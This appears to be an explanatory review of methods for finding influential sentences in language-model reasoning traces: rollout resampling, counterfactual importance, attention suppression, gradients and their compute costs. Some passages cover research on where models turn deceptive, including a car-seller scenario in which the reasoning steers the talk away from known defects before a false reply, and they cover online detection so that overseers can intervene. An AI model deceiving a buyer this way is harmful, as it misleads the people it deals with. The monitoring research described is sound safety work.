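# Detecting influential model outputs during generation, compared with measuring influence afterwards

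## What makes part of a model's output influential, and when can that be known?

A language model writes its output a small piece at a time, and some pieces affect the final result much more than others. One sentence in a long stretch of reasoning can turn a probable wrong answer into a probable right one, while the forty sentences around it don't change the odds. Researchers have two main ways to find the influential sentences. Retrospective attribution scores sentences once the output is complete, often by having the model regenerate the rest of the output many times from many different points. An online detector scores them while the model is still writing, which is harder because much of the evidence does not exist yet, but a person or program overseeing the model would need these early scores to step in before the output is finished.

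### Sampling, prefixes and rollouts

A language model generates text in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and one token is drawn at random according to those probabilities. That token is added to the text, which the model then uses to compute the next set of probabilities. Two settings usually shape the draw. Temperature makes the probabilities more or less even, and top-p sampling excludes the least likely tokens. *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025), a study of which reasoning sentences matter, used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95. With settings like these, the same question can produce different text on each attempt, and sometimes a different answer.

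Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. The full text of one attempt, including the reasoning, is called a trace. Traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Each token depends on all the tokens before it, so a token sampled by chance near the start can affect the text all the way to the end. Bogdan and Macar point out in a post about the same work that one trace is a single sample from everything the model might have written, and that one has to sample again to learn about the rest.

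That is what a rollout does. Take a prefix (the trace up to some chosen point), hand it back to the model, and let the model write on to the end with fresh random draws. A hundred rollouts from one prefix give a hundred final answers, and the share of each answer is the outcome distribution at that prefix. Most studies care about one outcome in particular, such as a correct answer or a deceptive one. The probability that a continuation from the prefix ends in that outcome is the continuation value, V. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, estimate it in the usual way:

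V ≈ (rollouts that end in the outcome) / K, where K is the number of rollouts from the prefix.

The estimate is rough when K is small. Its standard error is √(V(1 − V)/K). At V = 0.5, this is 0.125 with 16 rollouts and 0.05 with 100. Subhnil and colleagues used between 4 and 16 rollouts per prefix, and Bogdan and colleagues used 100.

The influence of a token or sentence is the change in the outcome distribution that writing it causes. When only one outcome is of interest, influence is V, the probability of that outcome, after the sentence minus V before it. This measure misses some changes, such as when a sentence moves the model from one wrong answer to another without changing the probability of a correct answer. A large change in V between neighbouring prefixes is called a jump, and the threshold for "large" is a convention. In *The Point of No Return*, Merrill and Srivastava (2026) study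 how models come to deceive in settings such as card games and sales talks. They use a threshold of 0.3, which is roughly three standard errors with their 50 continuations per prefix. Many traces have no such jump. Depending on the model, between 16% and 58% of the deceptive traces in their collection contained a jump towards deception. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) applies the same idea to single tokens and defines a forking token as one whose replacement leads to a very different outcome.

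While a model computes the next token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations, or "hidden states" in some papers. A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict something from those numbers, such as whether the final answer will be right.

### A five-sentence example

Suppose a model gets this question: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 4 or by 6? The tempting answer is 41, which is the 25 multiples of 4 plus the 16 multiples of 6, and it is wrong because it counts numbers such as 12 twice. The correct answer is 33. From the bare question, before any reasoning, 40 of 100 rollouts end in 33, 50 end in 41 and 10 end somewhere else, so V starts at 0.40. The model then writes five sentences. (The figures are invented for the purpose of illustration.)

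| Sentence | V before | V after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "I need the numbers up to 100 that 4 or 6 divides." | 0.40 | 0.42 | +0.02 |
| 2. "There are 25 multiples of 4 and 16 multiples of 6." | 0.42 | 0.38 | −0.04 |
| 3. "Some numbers, like 12, are on both lists, so I should subtract the overlap." | 0.38 | 0.86 | +0.48 |
| 4. "The overlap is the multiples of 12, and there are 8." | 0.86 | 0.87 | +0.01 |
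| 5. "So the answer is 25 + 16 − 8 = 33." | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.13 |

Sentence 3 is the influential one, because without it the model usually adds 25 and 16 and stops. The changes at sentences 1 and 2 are too small to distinguish from sampling noise with 100 rollouts. Sentence 5 states the correct answer, which raises V by 0.13 to 1.00 by removing the remaining chance of a slip, such as subtracting the overlap twice.

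Sentence 4 calculates the overlap of 8, which this method needs to reach 33. Its influence is still close to zero, because once the model has decided to subtract the overlap, nearly every continuation calculates its size. Bogdan and colleagues make the same point about real traces, where a computation can be necessary for the answer and still be predetermined by something the model wrote earlier.

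Sentences in which a model appears to doubt itself can be just as misleading. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut reasoning traces off after each sentence, made the model answer immediately, and recorded its confidence. In three model families, the answer typically settled at a single sentence, well before the reasoning ended. The models often kept hedging and rechecking after that sentence, but the probability of the final answer barely changed. When the researchers altered 20% of the numbers in the text after the settling point, one of the models, gpt-oss-20b, still gave its original answer in 95% of runs, compared with 61% when they altered numbers before it.

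This is decent evidence that much late rechecking doesn't affect the answer. However, Scalena and colleagues kept only traces in which the reasoning raised the model's confidence substantially, which makes a clear settling point more likely to appear. Also, a forced answer, unlike a rollout, shows what the model would answer if it had to stop now, so it can miss the influence of a sentence that starts useful work but has not yet produced a result.

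A sentence's wording does not determine its influence either. If the model in the example repeated sentence 3 word for word after sentence 4, the repetition would have almost no effect. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *ARBOR* that a step's contribution depends on the state that earlier steps have established, and that methods which look only at local signals will misjudge it.

### Influence, error and risk

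People reading a failed trace usually start by looking for the mistake, which means checking whether each sentence is true or follows from what came before. Judging a sentence's influence instead requires comparing how the output could have continued before the sentence was written with how it could continue afterwards.

The two often coincide. Subhnil and colleagues describe a trace that sets up a valid approach, makes a sign error and then develops the resulting wrong branch. The continuation value is high before the sign error and near zero after it. But traces that end in a correct answer can also contain flawed steps. If sentence 2 in the example had counted 17 multiples of 6, and the model usually recounted before adding, V would hardly have moved.

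Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured how often a mistake does not influence the outcome. They took failed runs of a coding agent, a model that works through a software task by issuing one command after another, and restarted the agent many times from intermediate steps to see how often it would still succeed. They also asked four strong language models to read each failed run and mark the first mistake. For 66% of the marks, the agent's chance of success did not drop at the marked step. These measurements are coarse, since some used only 16 continuations on each side of a mark, which is enough to detect a drop of about 0.3 but not to rule out one of 0.1. Still, large drops were rare, with only 4 of the 95 distinct steps they tested showing a drop of 0.2 or more.

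The reverse also occurs, as in one of their runs on the plotting library matplotlib. At step 6 the agent ran a harmless file search, and its success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 because the search accompanied a decision to pursue the wrong part of the code. A reader looking for errors would have had no reason to stop at that step, and none of the four judges marked it. Three marked step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis, and the fourth marked step 49, a test run that passed.

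Harm works the same way as error here. Merrill and Srivastava state explicitly that a sentence counts in their analysis because fixing it in place changes how often the continuations turn deceptive, and that the sentence need not be deceptive itself. In one of their settings, a car seller knows of defects that the buyer does not. The seller's reasoning might, for example, settle on the line "I'll keep the talk on the service history", which contains no lie but may decide whether the seller deceives the buyer. Ten sentences later, the seller could draft a false reply that was by then almost certain.

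Risk is a separate notion that applies to prefixes. A prefix is risky if a bad outcome is likely from that point. In the example, the prefix ending with sentence 2 is risky because the model has a 62% chance of getting the answer wrong from there. Sentence 2 added very little to that risk, since the chance was already 60% before the model had written anything. *Inject a Turn, Not a Token* (2026) took failed attempts by a small model, Qwen3-4B, at the AIME 2026 mathematics competition and sampled 16 continuations from each of ten evenly spaced prefixes. In the traces it shows, the success rate is high at the early prefixes, drops sharply, and stays low. Every prefix after the drop is risky, but the influential text lies somewhere in the stretch where the drop occurs, and ten prefixes can locate it only to within about a tenth of the trace.

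A trace can also be risky from start to finish without a harmful jump. Subhnil and colleagues reserve the term "capability gap" for wrong traces in which the estimated success rate never rises above 0.1, even at the bare question. This was the most common type of failure in both models they tested. With a success rate that low, no sentence could have reduced it by much. A detector that predicts failure well will flag such a trace from the start, but it won't have located a harmful jump, because the trace doesn't contain one.

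### Four moments at which a score can exist

A score for sentence 3 of the example could become available before the model samples the sentence, just after the model writes it, later in the same generation, or after the generation ends. A score available before the end is online if it uses only the prefix that exists at that moment, while a score that needs the finished trace is retrospective.

At the end of sentence 2, before the next sentence is generated, a detector has the text so far, the activations, and the probabilities for the next token. It can use those probabilities to compute an entropy, −Σ p log p, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. *HARP* (2024) uses this entropy as its measure of token-level uncertainty. At best, such a score can show that something is about to be decided. Suppose that 40% of continuations from this point bring up the overlap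 and then succeed at a rate of 0.86, while the other 60% do not and succeed at a rate of 0.06. The average is 0.4 × 0.86 + 0.6 × 0.06 = 0.38, which is the value in the table. Even a detector that knew all of these numbers could not tell which kind of continuation the model would sample.

Just after a sentence is generated, a detector can use both the sentence and the activations that the model computed over it. Merrill and Srivastava train classifiers to predict whether a sentence is a jump, using input from the prefix up to and including that sentence. They point out that a reliable classifier would let a system revise the sentence and resume instead of discarding the whole trace. In principle, one could also pause the model here and run 100 rollouts from just before the sentence and 100 from just after it. This would give the same measurement as a retrospective study, but the obstacle is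 the compute needed for 200 rollouts per sentence.

Text later in the same generation can reveal that an earlier sentence was influential. If a detector flags sentence 3 of a five-sentence output after sentence 4, the detection delay is one sentence, and the lead time, meaning the output still to come, is also one sentence. When Scalena and colleagues grade their probe, they count an alarm as a detection if it comes within two sentences after the answer settles.

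**After generation ends**, the final answer and every later sentence are available, and rollouts can start from any prefix. Some scores are defined so that they can be computed only at this stage. For example, Subhnil and colleagues locate the failing step of a trace using the best continuation value at the current prefix or any later one, and the later prefixes do not yet exist during generation.

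Waiting therefore provides better evidence but leaves less of the output open to change. An alarm just before sentence 3 leaves three sentences to shape, but it can't show whether sentence 3 will help or hurt. An alarm just after sentence 3 leaves two sentences, and it must be based on the idea itself because the consequences haven't appeared yet. Once sentence 5 is written, the evidence is clear, but the only decisions left are whether to use the answer and whether to try again.

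In one trace from *Thought Anchors*, R1-Distill-Qwen-14B is asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model first calculates 5 × 4 = 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 0110 in binary and the zero at the front does not count. Accuracy across rollouts falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, even though sentence 12 mentions that there might be a leading zero. Accuracy then rises sharply at sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value of 66666₁₆ in decimal". No other sentence in the trace has a higher measured influence.

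Before sentence 13, the outcome was still open. Bogdan and colleagues list five other sentences that the model produced at that point when they resampled. Proposals to start by converting the number to decimal and to convert it step by step each led to a correct answer. A proposal to convert the first few digits to binary led to a wrong one, as did two vaguer openings. Each alternative has only one recorded ending, so the list shows the variety of paths but not how likely each was. Just after sentence 13, a detector would have had to recognise a mild suggestion, worded as an afterthought, as the turning point of the attempt. The result "19 bits" first appears at sentence 41, and the next sentences address the conflict with the model's earlier figure of 20. A detector that waited for the 19 would have been 28 sentences late, though still more than 30 sentences ahead of the point where the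 rollouts all agreed on the correct answer.

Looking back at the finished trace would not have been enough on its own either. The researchers needed full rollouts to find the role of sentence 13. When they instead cut the trace off and forced an immediate answer, they missed it because the decimal calculation had not happened yet. Bogdan and Macar add that people who judge importance by reading a finished transcript will often fail to pick out the most influential sentences.

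## How is influence measured after the output is finished?

Rollouts, like the ones that revealed the role of sentence 13, are the closest thing researchers have to a direct measurement of influence. They are also slow and take a lot of compute, so several groups have developed scores that need no full rollouts, most of which are computed on the finished trace. These scores don't all measure the same thing, and the few comparisons between them show only loose agreement.

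### Resampling at every token

The method goes back to *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (December 2024). The paper had a model write one trace, the base path, for example by taking the most probable token at every position, and recorded the probabilities of the leading alternatives. It then substituted every alternative that was probable enough at each position and sampled a batch of completions from each substitution. A second language model extracted the final answers from the completions.

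Write o(t, w) for the outcome distribution when token w stands at position t. Averaging over the possible tokens, each weighted by its probability, gives the outcome distribution just before position t:

o(t) = Σ_w p(w | prefix) · o(t, w)

The team also weighted each completion by the probability the model assigned it, so these distributions differ from the plain shares of answers that later studies use.

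A sudden change in o(t) along the base path suggests that the model has just written something influential. To separate real changes from sampling noise, the team reduced o(t) to one number per position, its distance from the distribution at the start of the trace. They then fitted a change-point model, which fits a separate straight line to each segment of the series and estimates where the breaks between segments lie. They accepted that a trace had a break when having at least one was more than nine times as probable as having none. Because two quite different distributions can be equally far from the starting one, this method can miss a switch from one wrong answer to another.

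The token-specific distributions o(t, w) show something that the series cannot, namely what would have happened after a token that the model didn't draw. If w* is the token in the base path, d a distance between distributions and ε a threshold, the hazard at position t is

h(t) = Σ_w p(w | prefix) · 1[ d(o(t, w), o(t, w*)) > ε ]

where the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is the probability that a fresh draw at that one position would have led to a clearly different set of outcomes. A position can have a high hazard even though the base path runs smoothly through it.

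The team applied the method to GPT-3.5 on seven tasks. For one question about film actors, the correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely outcome until the 34th token, when nearly all the probability shifted to Mia Sara, a wrong answer. Some forking tokens were unsurprising, such as the year in a sentence about the current date, but others were punctuation marks, spaces, or the choice between "that" and "who".

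### Resampling at every sentence

Bogdan and colleagues applied the same idea to sentences instead of tokens. A typical trace then has about 144 points to sample from, rather than 4,200, and a reader can interpret each one.

To score a sentence S, they sample 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends just before it. Each rollout opens with a replacement sentence T, which may or may not repeat what S said. They also sample 100 rollouts from the prefix that ends with S. A small embedding model then turns S and each T into lists of numbers, and the cosine similarity of the two lists serves as a measure of how close their meanings are. Replacements with a similarity of 0.8 or more drop out, 0.8 being the median over all the pairs in their data. Counterfactual importance compares the answers that follow the remaining replacements with the answers that follow S:

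importance(S) = D_KL[ p(answer | T in place of S, T different in meaning) ‖ p(answer | S) ]

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For distributions P and Q it equals Σ P(a) log(P(a)/Q(a)), summed over the answers a, and it is zero when P and Q are identical. Unlike a change in V, it reflects a switch between two wrong answers. But it has no sign, so a sentence that leads an attempt to the right answer can get the same score as one that leads it to a wrong answer. It also becomes infinite if some answer occurs after the replacements but never after S, so estimates from a limited number of rollouts need smoothing.

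The effect of the filter is easiest to see at sentence 3 of the five-sentence example. Continuations succeed at a rate of 0.86 after that sentence, but only 0.06 when they leave out the overlap. The unfiltered measure compares 0.86 with the average success rate of 0.38, while the filtered measure compares it with 0.06. If answers count only as right or wrong, the filter raises the divergence from 0.61 to 1.63 (with natural logarithms). More generally, if a share q of the replacements differ in meaning from S, and the rest lead to the same outcomes as S, the unfiltered change in an answer's probability is q times the filtered change.

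Unfiltered resampling estimates influence as defined earlier, which is how much it mattered that the model wrote S and not another random draw. Adding the filter means resampling instead estimates how much would have changed if the model had written something with a different meaning, even if the model was unlikely to write it.

Sentence 4 of the example calculates the overlap. If 97 of the 100 replacements also calculate it, the filter leaves three rollouts to estimate a distribution from. Bogdan and colleagues warn that their measure has a high variance when fewer than about ten replacements remain. The filter probably also discards some of the replacements that matter most in arithmetic, because an embedding model is likely to treat "There are 9" and "there are 8" as near-duplicates even though they lead to different answers.

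The early version of the paper, from June 2025, describes 20 traces by R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten problems from the MATH benchmark. GPT-4o labelled every sentence by its function. Calculations made up 33% of sentences, recalled facts 20%, planning 16% and "uncertainty management", which covers doubt and backtracking, 14%. Planning and uncertainty management had a higher average counterfactual importance than calculations and recalled facts, and the researchers found the same pattern with R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Statements of the final answer scored lowest. The researchers named the high-scoring sentences thought anchors.

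The main finding has stayed the same across versions of the paper. In the first version, Bogdan and colleagues presented resampling alongside two methods based on attention, discussed below. In the latest version, v4, they lead with resampling and use attention as supporting evidence that later sentences draw on the anchors. They also put more weight on links between pairs of sentences, and report that these links help predict how difficult a problem is and whether the reasoning in a subject area is sequential or diffuse.

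The researchers measure such a link by taking how often a sentence close to the later one appears in rollouts that keep the earlier sentence, and subtracting how often one appears in rollouts that don't. In a problem about the digits in a book's page numbers, a plan to count the 4's in the units place raised the chance of the sentence "Starting with the 4's" by 0.39. Links can also be negative, as when a sentence that added up the total lowered the chance of a later recheck by 0.22.

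Replacing a sentence doesn't always get rid of its content. A model that leaves out the remark about the overlap at sentence 3 might make it two sentences later, while checking its sum. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan et al., 2025) calls this resilience and measures it by the number of interventions needed before the content stops coming back. The paper also defines a stricter score, counterfactual++ importance, which compares the original with rollouts in which the content never appears. An idea that the model would have reached anyway can score low on the ordinary measure and high on the stricter one. The ordinary measure is the relevant one for deciding whether to intervene at a particular sentence, because deleting a resilient sentence once has little effect.

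### How much depends on the definition

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) also use rollouts at every step, but without the filter or the divergence. They measure influence as the change in V, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage. By default, the outcome is the answer that the original trace gave, whether right or wrong. They sampled 50 rollouts per step from small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems.

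With 50 rollouts on each side of a step, the standard error of the difference in V is about 0.1 when V is near 0.5. A long trace has hundreds of steps, so testing each one separately would produce many false alarms. Du and colleagues instead model V as a series of flat stretches with breaks between them, which pools data from neighbouring prefixes. They set the method to find a break in only 2% of series with no real change. They count a step as consequential if, given the rollouts, there is at least a 95% probability that it moved V by more than 0.1.

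Consequential steps were fairly rare, as *Thought Anchors* would suggest, and expressions of doubt again ranked high in correct traces. But calculations also ranked high when the 1.7-billion-parameter model reasoned at length before answering. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, steps that stated the final answer were consequential most often, although this category had the lowest scores in *Thought Anchors*.

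The two studies differ in several ways, including their models, how they divide text into steps, and whether they use an average score or a threshold. The filter may explain part of the contrast between their findings. A small model makes arithmetic mistakes, so whether a calculation will come out right is uncertain until the model writes it. The advantage reflects the result, but a filter that keeps only replacements with a different meaning is likely to miss it, for the reason given above. The finding that planning matters more than calculation therefore holds for one measure and two mid-sized models, and may not hold for models that calculate less reliably.

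Du and colleagues also found traces with no single turning point. When the model that reasoned at length gave a wrong answer, the probability of that answer had climbed gradually in 59% of cases, and one step accounted for at least half of the climb in only 24%. Any method that ranks sentences will still return a top sentence in the gradual cases, but that sentence may have contributed only a small part of the total change.

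### Forcing an immediate answer

One variant skips the rest of the reasoning. The researcher cuts the trace off after a sentence, makes the model answer immediately, and repeats this with the trace cut just before that sentence. The difference between the two sets of answers is the sentence's forced-answer importance. Each sample takes a few tokens, whereas a rollout can take thousands.

This ranking is close to the reverse of the one from rollouts. Calculations score high on forced-answer importance, while planning and doubt score high on resampling. In the five-sentence example, suppose that forced answers are correct 20% of the time after sentence 2, 30% after sentence 3 and 85% after sentence 4 (again, invented figures). The decision to subtract the overlap (sentence 3) scores only 0.10, because a model that has to answer immediately doesn't yet have the number to subtract. Calculating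 that number (sentence 4) scores 0.55. With rollouts, the decision scored 0.48 and the calculation 0.01.

Forced answers measure how much of the solution is already written down, while rollouts measure what the model is going to do. Someone who wants to stop a model early to save tokens needs the forced-answer measure. It is less suitable for finding the turning point of an attempt, since it failed to pick out sentence 13.

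### Scores from attention and gradients

The remaining methods don't regenerate the text. Many of them use attention, the mechanism that brings information from earlier tokens into a model's current computation. Each layer contains many attention heads, and for every token, each head computes weights over the preceding tokens. The weights sum to one and determine how much information the head takes from each preceding token.

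Bogdan and colleagues average these weights over sentences to measure how much attention each sentence receives from later ones, excluding its nearest neighbours. In most heads the attention is spread fairly widely, but in some, which they call receiver heads, it concentrates on the same few earlier sentences. A sentence's receiver-head score is the average attention it receives across the most concentrated heads. Sentences involving planning, doubt or self-checking received more attention than those with calculations or recalled facts. The score takes almost no compute, but it can only be calculated after the later sentences have been generated.

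Attention scores show which earlier sentences later computation draws on. They don't show whether drawing on those sentences changes the result, and the researchers say that attention weights are not a causal measure. A sentence's position also distorts its score. Sentences late in a trace share the same total attention with more predecessors, which lowers their scores, but they are also closer to the sentences that follow them, which raises their scores.

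To test whether receiver heads matter, the researchers disabled them and measured accuracy on 32 problems. Disabling 512 receiver heads, more than a quarter of the model's total heads, reduced accuracy from 64% to 28%. Disabling the same number of other heads in the same layers reduced it to 37%. With 256 heads disabled, accuracy was 49% for receiver heads and 53% for other heads, a difference too small to be conclusive. These results support a modest role for receiver heads as a group. *Exploration of Counterfactual Importance and Attention Heads*, a follow-up, found no significant effect from disabling them in Qwen3 14B, but it tested only one problem, so it is weak evidence against the original result.

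**Attention suppression** gets closer to measuring cause and effect. The researcher keeps the whole trace unchanged, prevents later tokens from attending to one chosen sentence, and records how much the model's next-token probabilities change over each later sentence. This captures direct dependence within a fixed text. Bogdan and colleagues list as one of the method's limitations that blocking attention to a sentence puts the model in a situation that never arises in normal use.

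In the binary-digits trace, suppression strongly links sentence 12, a remark about a leading zero, to sentence 43, where the model states the conflicting result of 19, and to sentence 66, where it attributes the conflict to the leading zeros. Resampling instead identifies sentence 13 as influential. Both results make sense, because the later explanation draws on the idea in sentence 12 even though writing that sentence did not improve the model's chances of success.

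Chang (2026), in *Directional Reasoning Trajectory Change (DRTC)*, applies the same kind of blocking at only a few points. DRTC begins by scoring every token position for signs of an open decision. The score adds up the entropy of the next-token distribution, the closeness of the two most probable tokens, and the shift in predictions between the five tokens before and the five tokens after. The eight highest-scoring positions, subject to a minimum spacing, become pivots. At each pivot, Chang blocks attention to one earlier chunk of 16 tokens at a time, leaves all the text in place, and records how the log-probabilities of the next token move. He then measures how much of that movement lies along a fixed direction, which runs from the model's predictions at the first pivot to its predictions at the last. The score of chunk i is

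DRTC(i) = Σ_k u_k · w_k,i · δ_k,i

where u_k is the weight of pivot k, w_k,i is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the contribution of chunks with no reliable effect on the pivot, and δ_k,i is the movement along the fixed direction. A positive score means that the chunk pushed the model's predictions the way the trace went on to develop.

This captures steering within the actual trace. It doesn't require a final answer, so it also works on unfinished or open-ended text. On 24 problems and four small models, the top 5% of chunks accounted for 23–28% of the total influence. In a larger test on 500 problems, blocking had a stronger effect at the pivots than at randomly chosen spans in 355 cases. The way pivots are chosen weakens this evidence, since the method selects them for being unsettled and unsettled predictions should be easier to move. Next-token predictions also reflect grammar and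 wording, so a line between two of them only indirectly represents the direction of an argument. In a more relevant test, Chang found that altering the top-ranked chunks left the correct answer less probable than altering random chunks at matched positions did, although he used a subset filtered for stability.

Gradients can also be used to estimate how strongly a later step depends on an earlier one, without removing anything. A gradient is the rate at which one quantity inside the model would change if another changed very slightly. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) uses gradients between steps to select a small core of each trace. It compares the plain gradient with two refinements, one that multiplies the gradient by the input and one, integrated gradients, that averages it over several points between a neutral baseline and the real input.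 The cores were similar in size, at roughly 20–30% of the part of the trace that was sufficient for the answer. This suggests that the extra computation for integrated gradients adds little, though the three methods may have selected different steps. All three measure sensitivity to small changes near the text as written, so they don't measure the effect of a change as large as switching to a different plan.

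### Removing a step

A more literal test is to delete a step from the finished trace, keep everything else, and see how much support for the answer falls. *Beyond Uniform Credit* (2026) did this for 13,737 spans from 1,467 completions. Most spans had a moderate effect and a minority had a very large one, and longer spans tended to matter more. Removing some spans increased support for the answer. These distractors were typically step headings, restatements of the question, or wordy preparation without any calculation. They were, if anything, slightly less common in incorrect completions, which supplied 83% of all spans but 76% of distractors. The paper nevertheless interprets the 76% figure as a sign of verbose reasoning in incorrect completions.

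Deleting a step tests whether the model still needs it given the text that follows, which can be very different from measuring the step's influence. If sentence 3 is deleted from the five-sentence example, the later sentences still give the size of the overlap, 8, and the answer, 25 + 16 − 8 = 33. The model will still answer 33, so the most influential sentence in the trace scores close to zero. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to deletion in general. It also objects to resampling, because a model can compensate for a missing step when it regenerates the text.

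Their alternative changes the model and leaves the text alone. For each step, they take a copy of the model and train it briefly to make that step less likely after its own prefix, while a second training term holds the copy's behaviour on other reasoning close to the original. The aim is to suppress the computation behind the step, which may also be preparing what comes later. They then take the answer that the original model gives when it has to respond immediately before the step, and compare how confident the two models are in it:

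credit(step n) = | average log-probability of the answer under the original model − the same under the altered copy |

This measures whether the model's current expectation of the answer relies on the computation that produces the step. Like forced-answer importance, it uses an immediate answer, but it can give credit to preparatory steps whose results haven't appeared yet. The definition would allow a score during generation because it never uses the text after the step, but each step needs a separate training run.

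Li and colleagues deleted increasing shares of the lowest-scoring steps from 50 correct traces. Accuracy generally held up better when steps were chosen by interventional step credit than by attention or entropy, especially when many steps were deleted. In another test, training that targeted high-credit steps changed the model's answers much more often than training that targeted low-credit steps. Accuracy on unrelated questions was about the same in both cases, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the difference. Neither test compares the scores with resampling, and a method can do well on the deletion test by finding steps that are dispensable once the rest of the trace exists.

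### How well the methods agree

Few studies have scored the same traces with two methods and reported the correlation. Rank correlations range from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means both methods put the sentences in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Receiver-head score and resampled effect on later sentences | 0.22 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.30) | Bogdan and colleagues, early version |
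| Receiver-head score and attention suppression | 0.19 (0.10 to 0.28) | Bogdan and colleagues, early version |
| Integrated gradients and the effect of removing an internal edit | 0.58 and 0.68 (medians for two models) | Im and colleagues |

The value of 0.22 is an average over 20 traces, and the correlation was positive in 18 of them. The relationship is therefore real, but using attention to pick out the sentences with large resampled effects would miss many of them. The resampling score is a sentence's average effect on the content of later sentences, so 0.22 doesn't measure how strongly attention correlates with influence on the final answer.

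The higher figures in the last row come from Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026), *Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave models accounts of ethical disputes, with and without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. They kept the response fixed and trained a small module to edit the model's activations so that its next-token probabilities matched those under the other prompt. They then scored the edit at each token with integrated gradients and compared the scores with the effects of switching off individual edits.

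Two features of this design favour agreement. Both measurements concern the same quantity, the match between next-token probabilities on a fixed text, and neither involves random continuations. The researchers also tested only ten edits per response, five of which had the largest gradient scores. Including these extremes tends to produce a higher correlation than ranking every token would. The correlation was still well below 1, which suggests that a fast approximation follows the actual effect imperfectly even under good conditions.

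Noise in the rollouts could account for some of the gap between 0.2 and 0.6. When two measures are noisy, the correlation between them shrinks roughly as follows:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Reliability is the share of a measure's variation that is real rather than noise. With 100 rollouts on each side and V near 0.5, a difference in V has a standard error of about 0.07. If most sentences truly change V by only about 0.03, just 16% of the variation in measured influence is real, and even a perfect competing score would have a correlation of only about 0.4 with it. The resampled effect on later sentences may be steadier because it averages over many sentences, but all of those values come from the same rollouts, so the errors don't cancel as fully as they would with independent samples. Splitting the rollouts into halves and correlating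 the two sets of scores would measure reliability directly.

However, rollout noise cannot explain the correlation of 0.19 between receiver-head scores and attention suppression, because both are computed from one fixed text without sampling. The position effects in the receiver-head scores may lower the correlation somewhat, but the more obvious explanation is that the two methods measure different things. A sentence can receive a lot of attention without affecting the model's predictions, for instance because the same information is available elsewhere in the text.

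The difference between planning and calculation also reverses between forced answers and rollouts in two separate models. This suggests that the two methods measure different things, because random error would blur the difference rather than reverse it in both models.

As a further check, Du and colleagues asked language models to read traces and identify the consequential steps. They also estimated a noise ceiling, the best score that any predictor could reach given the randomness in the rollouts. Capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the ceiling. A model that the researchers trained specifically for the task came reasonably close to the ceiling on traces with wrong answers, but stayed far below it on traces with correct ones. In one of their examples, two steps both begin with "Alternatively" and suggest a possible mistake. The first did not change the probability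 of the final answer, while the second uncovered a sign error and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

Different targets therefore explain at least part of the disagreement. Rollout noise adds to it, but nobody has established by how much. No correlation with resampling has been reported for DRTC or interventional step credit. Chang leaves that comparison to future work, and Li and colleagues validated their scores against pruning and changed answers. A high score from either method is some evidence that a step matters to the model's computation, but it can't yet replace measuring how much the outcome changed because the model wrote that step.

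## What does measuring influence with rollouts cost, and how far can the cost be cut?

Nearly all of the expense of rollouts is text that the model generates only so that someone can record how it ends. The amount is easy to estimate:

tokens ≈ prefixes × rollouts per prefix × average length left to write

The rollouts started after one sentence also serve as the rollouts started before the next, so a trace of n sentences needs rollouts from about n prefixes rather than 2n.

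### The bill for one trace

The traces in the early version of *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens, with 100 rollouts per sentence. An average prefix stops halfway through the trace and leaves about 2,104 tokens to write, which gives

144 × 100 × 2,104 ≈ 30 million tokens.

That is roughly 7,000 times the length of the trace. With K rollouts per prefix, the ratio is n × K / 2, so it grows with the number of sentences and doesn't depend on their length.

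Bogdan and colleagues do not report this figure, which is calculated from published averages. It is an upper estimate because they leave out the sentences after more than 98% of rollouts agree on the answer. Leaving these out removes a smaller share of the tokens than of the prefixes, because rollouts from later prefixes are shorter. If the answer settles 60% of the way through, skipping the rest removes 40% of the prefixes but only 16% of the tokens.

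Resampling at every token instead of every sentence would increase the total for the same trace to almost 900 million tokens, and to even more if each plausible alternative token gets its own batch of rollouts. For comparison, *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) estimates that using rollouts to produce one training example for a model that grades reasoning steps can take up to 20 million tokens and cost up to hundreds of dollars.

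### Why precision is expensive

The standard error given earlier, √(V(1 − V)/K), comes from treating the K rollouts as independent coin flips, each with variance V(1 − V), and averaging them. It is largest at V = 0.5, where it is 0.05 with 100 rollouts, 0.07 with 50 and 0.18 with 8.

The error is proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rollouts. Reducing it from 0.05 to 0.025 would take 400 rollouts per prefix and about 120 million tokens for the trace above.

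Influence is a difference between two such rates, which makes the error larger again by a factor of √2. Suppose a researcher wants a change of size Δ to stand three standard errors clear of zero. In the worst case, this requires

K = 4.5 / Δ²

rollouts on each side. A jump of 0.3 needs 50 and a change of 0.1 needs 450. Rollouts are therefore a reasonable way to find large jumps and a very expensive way to rank the many sentences with small effects.

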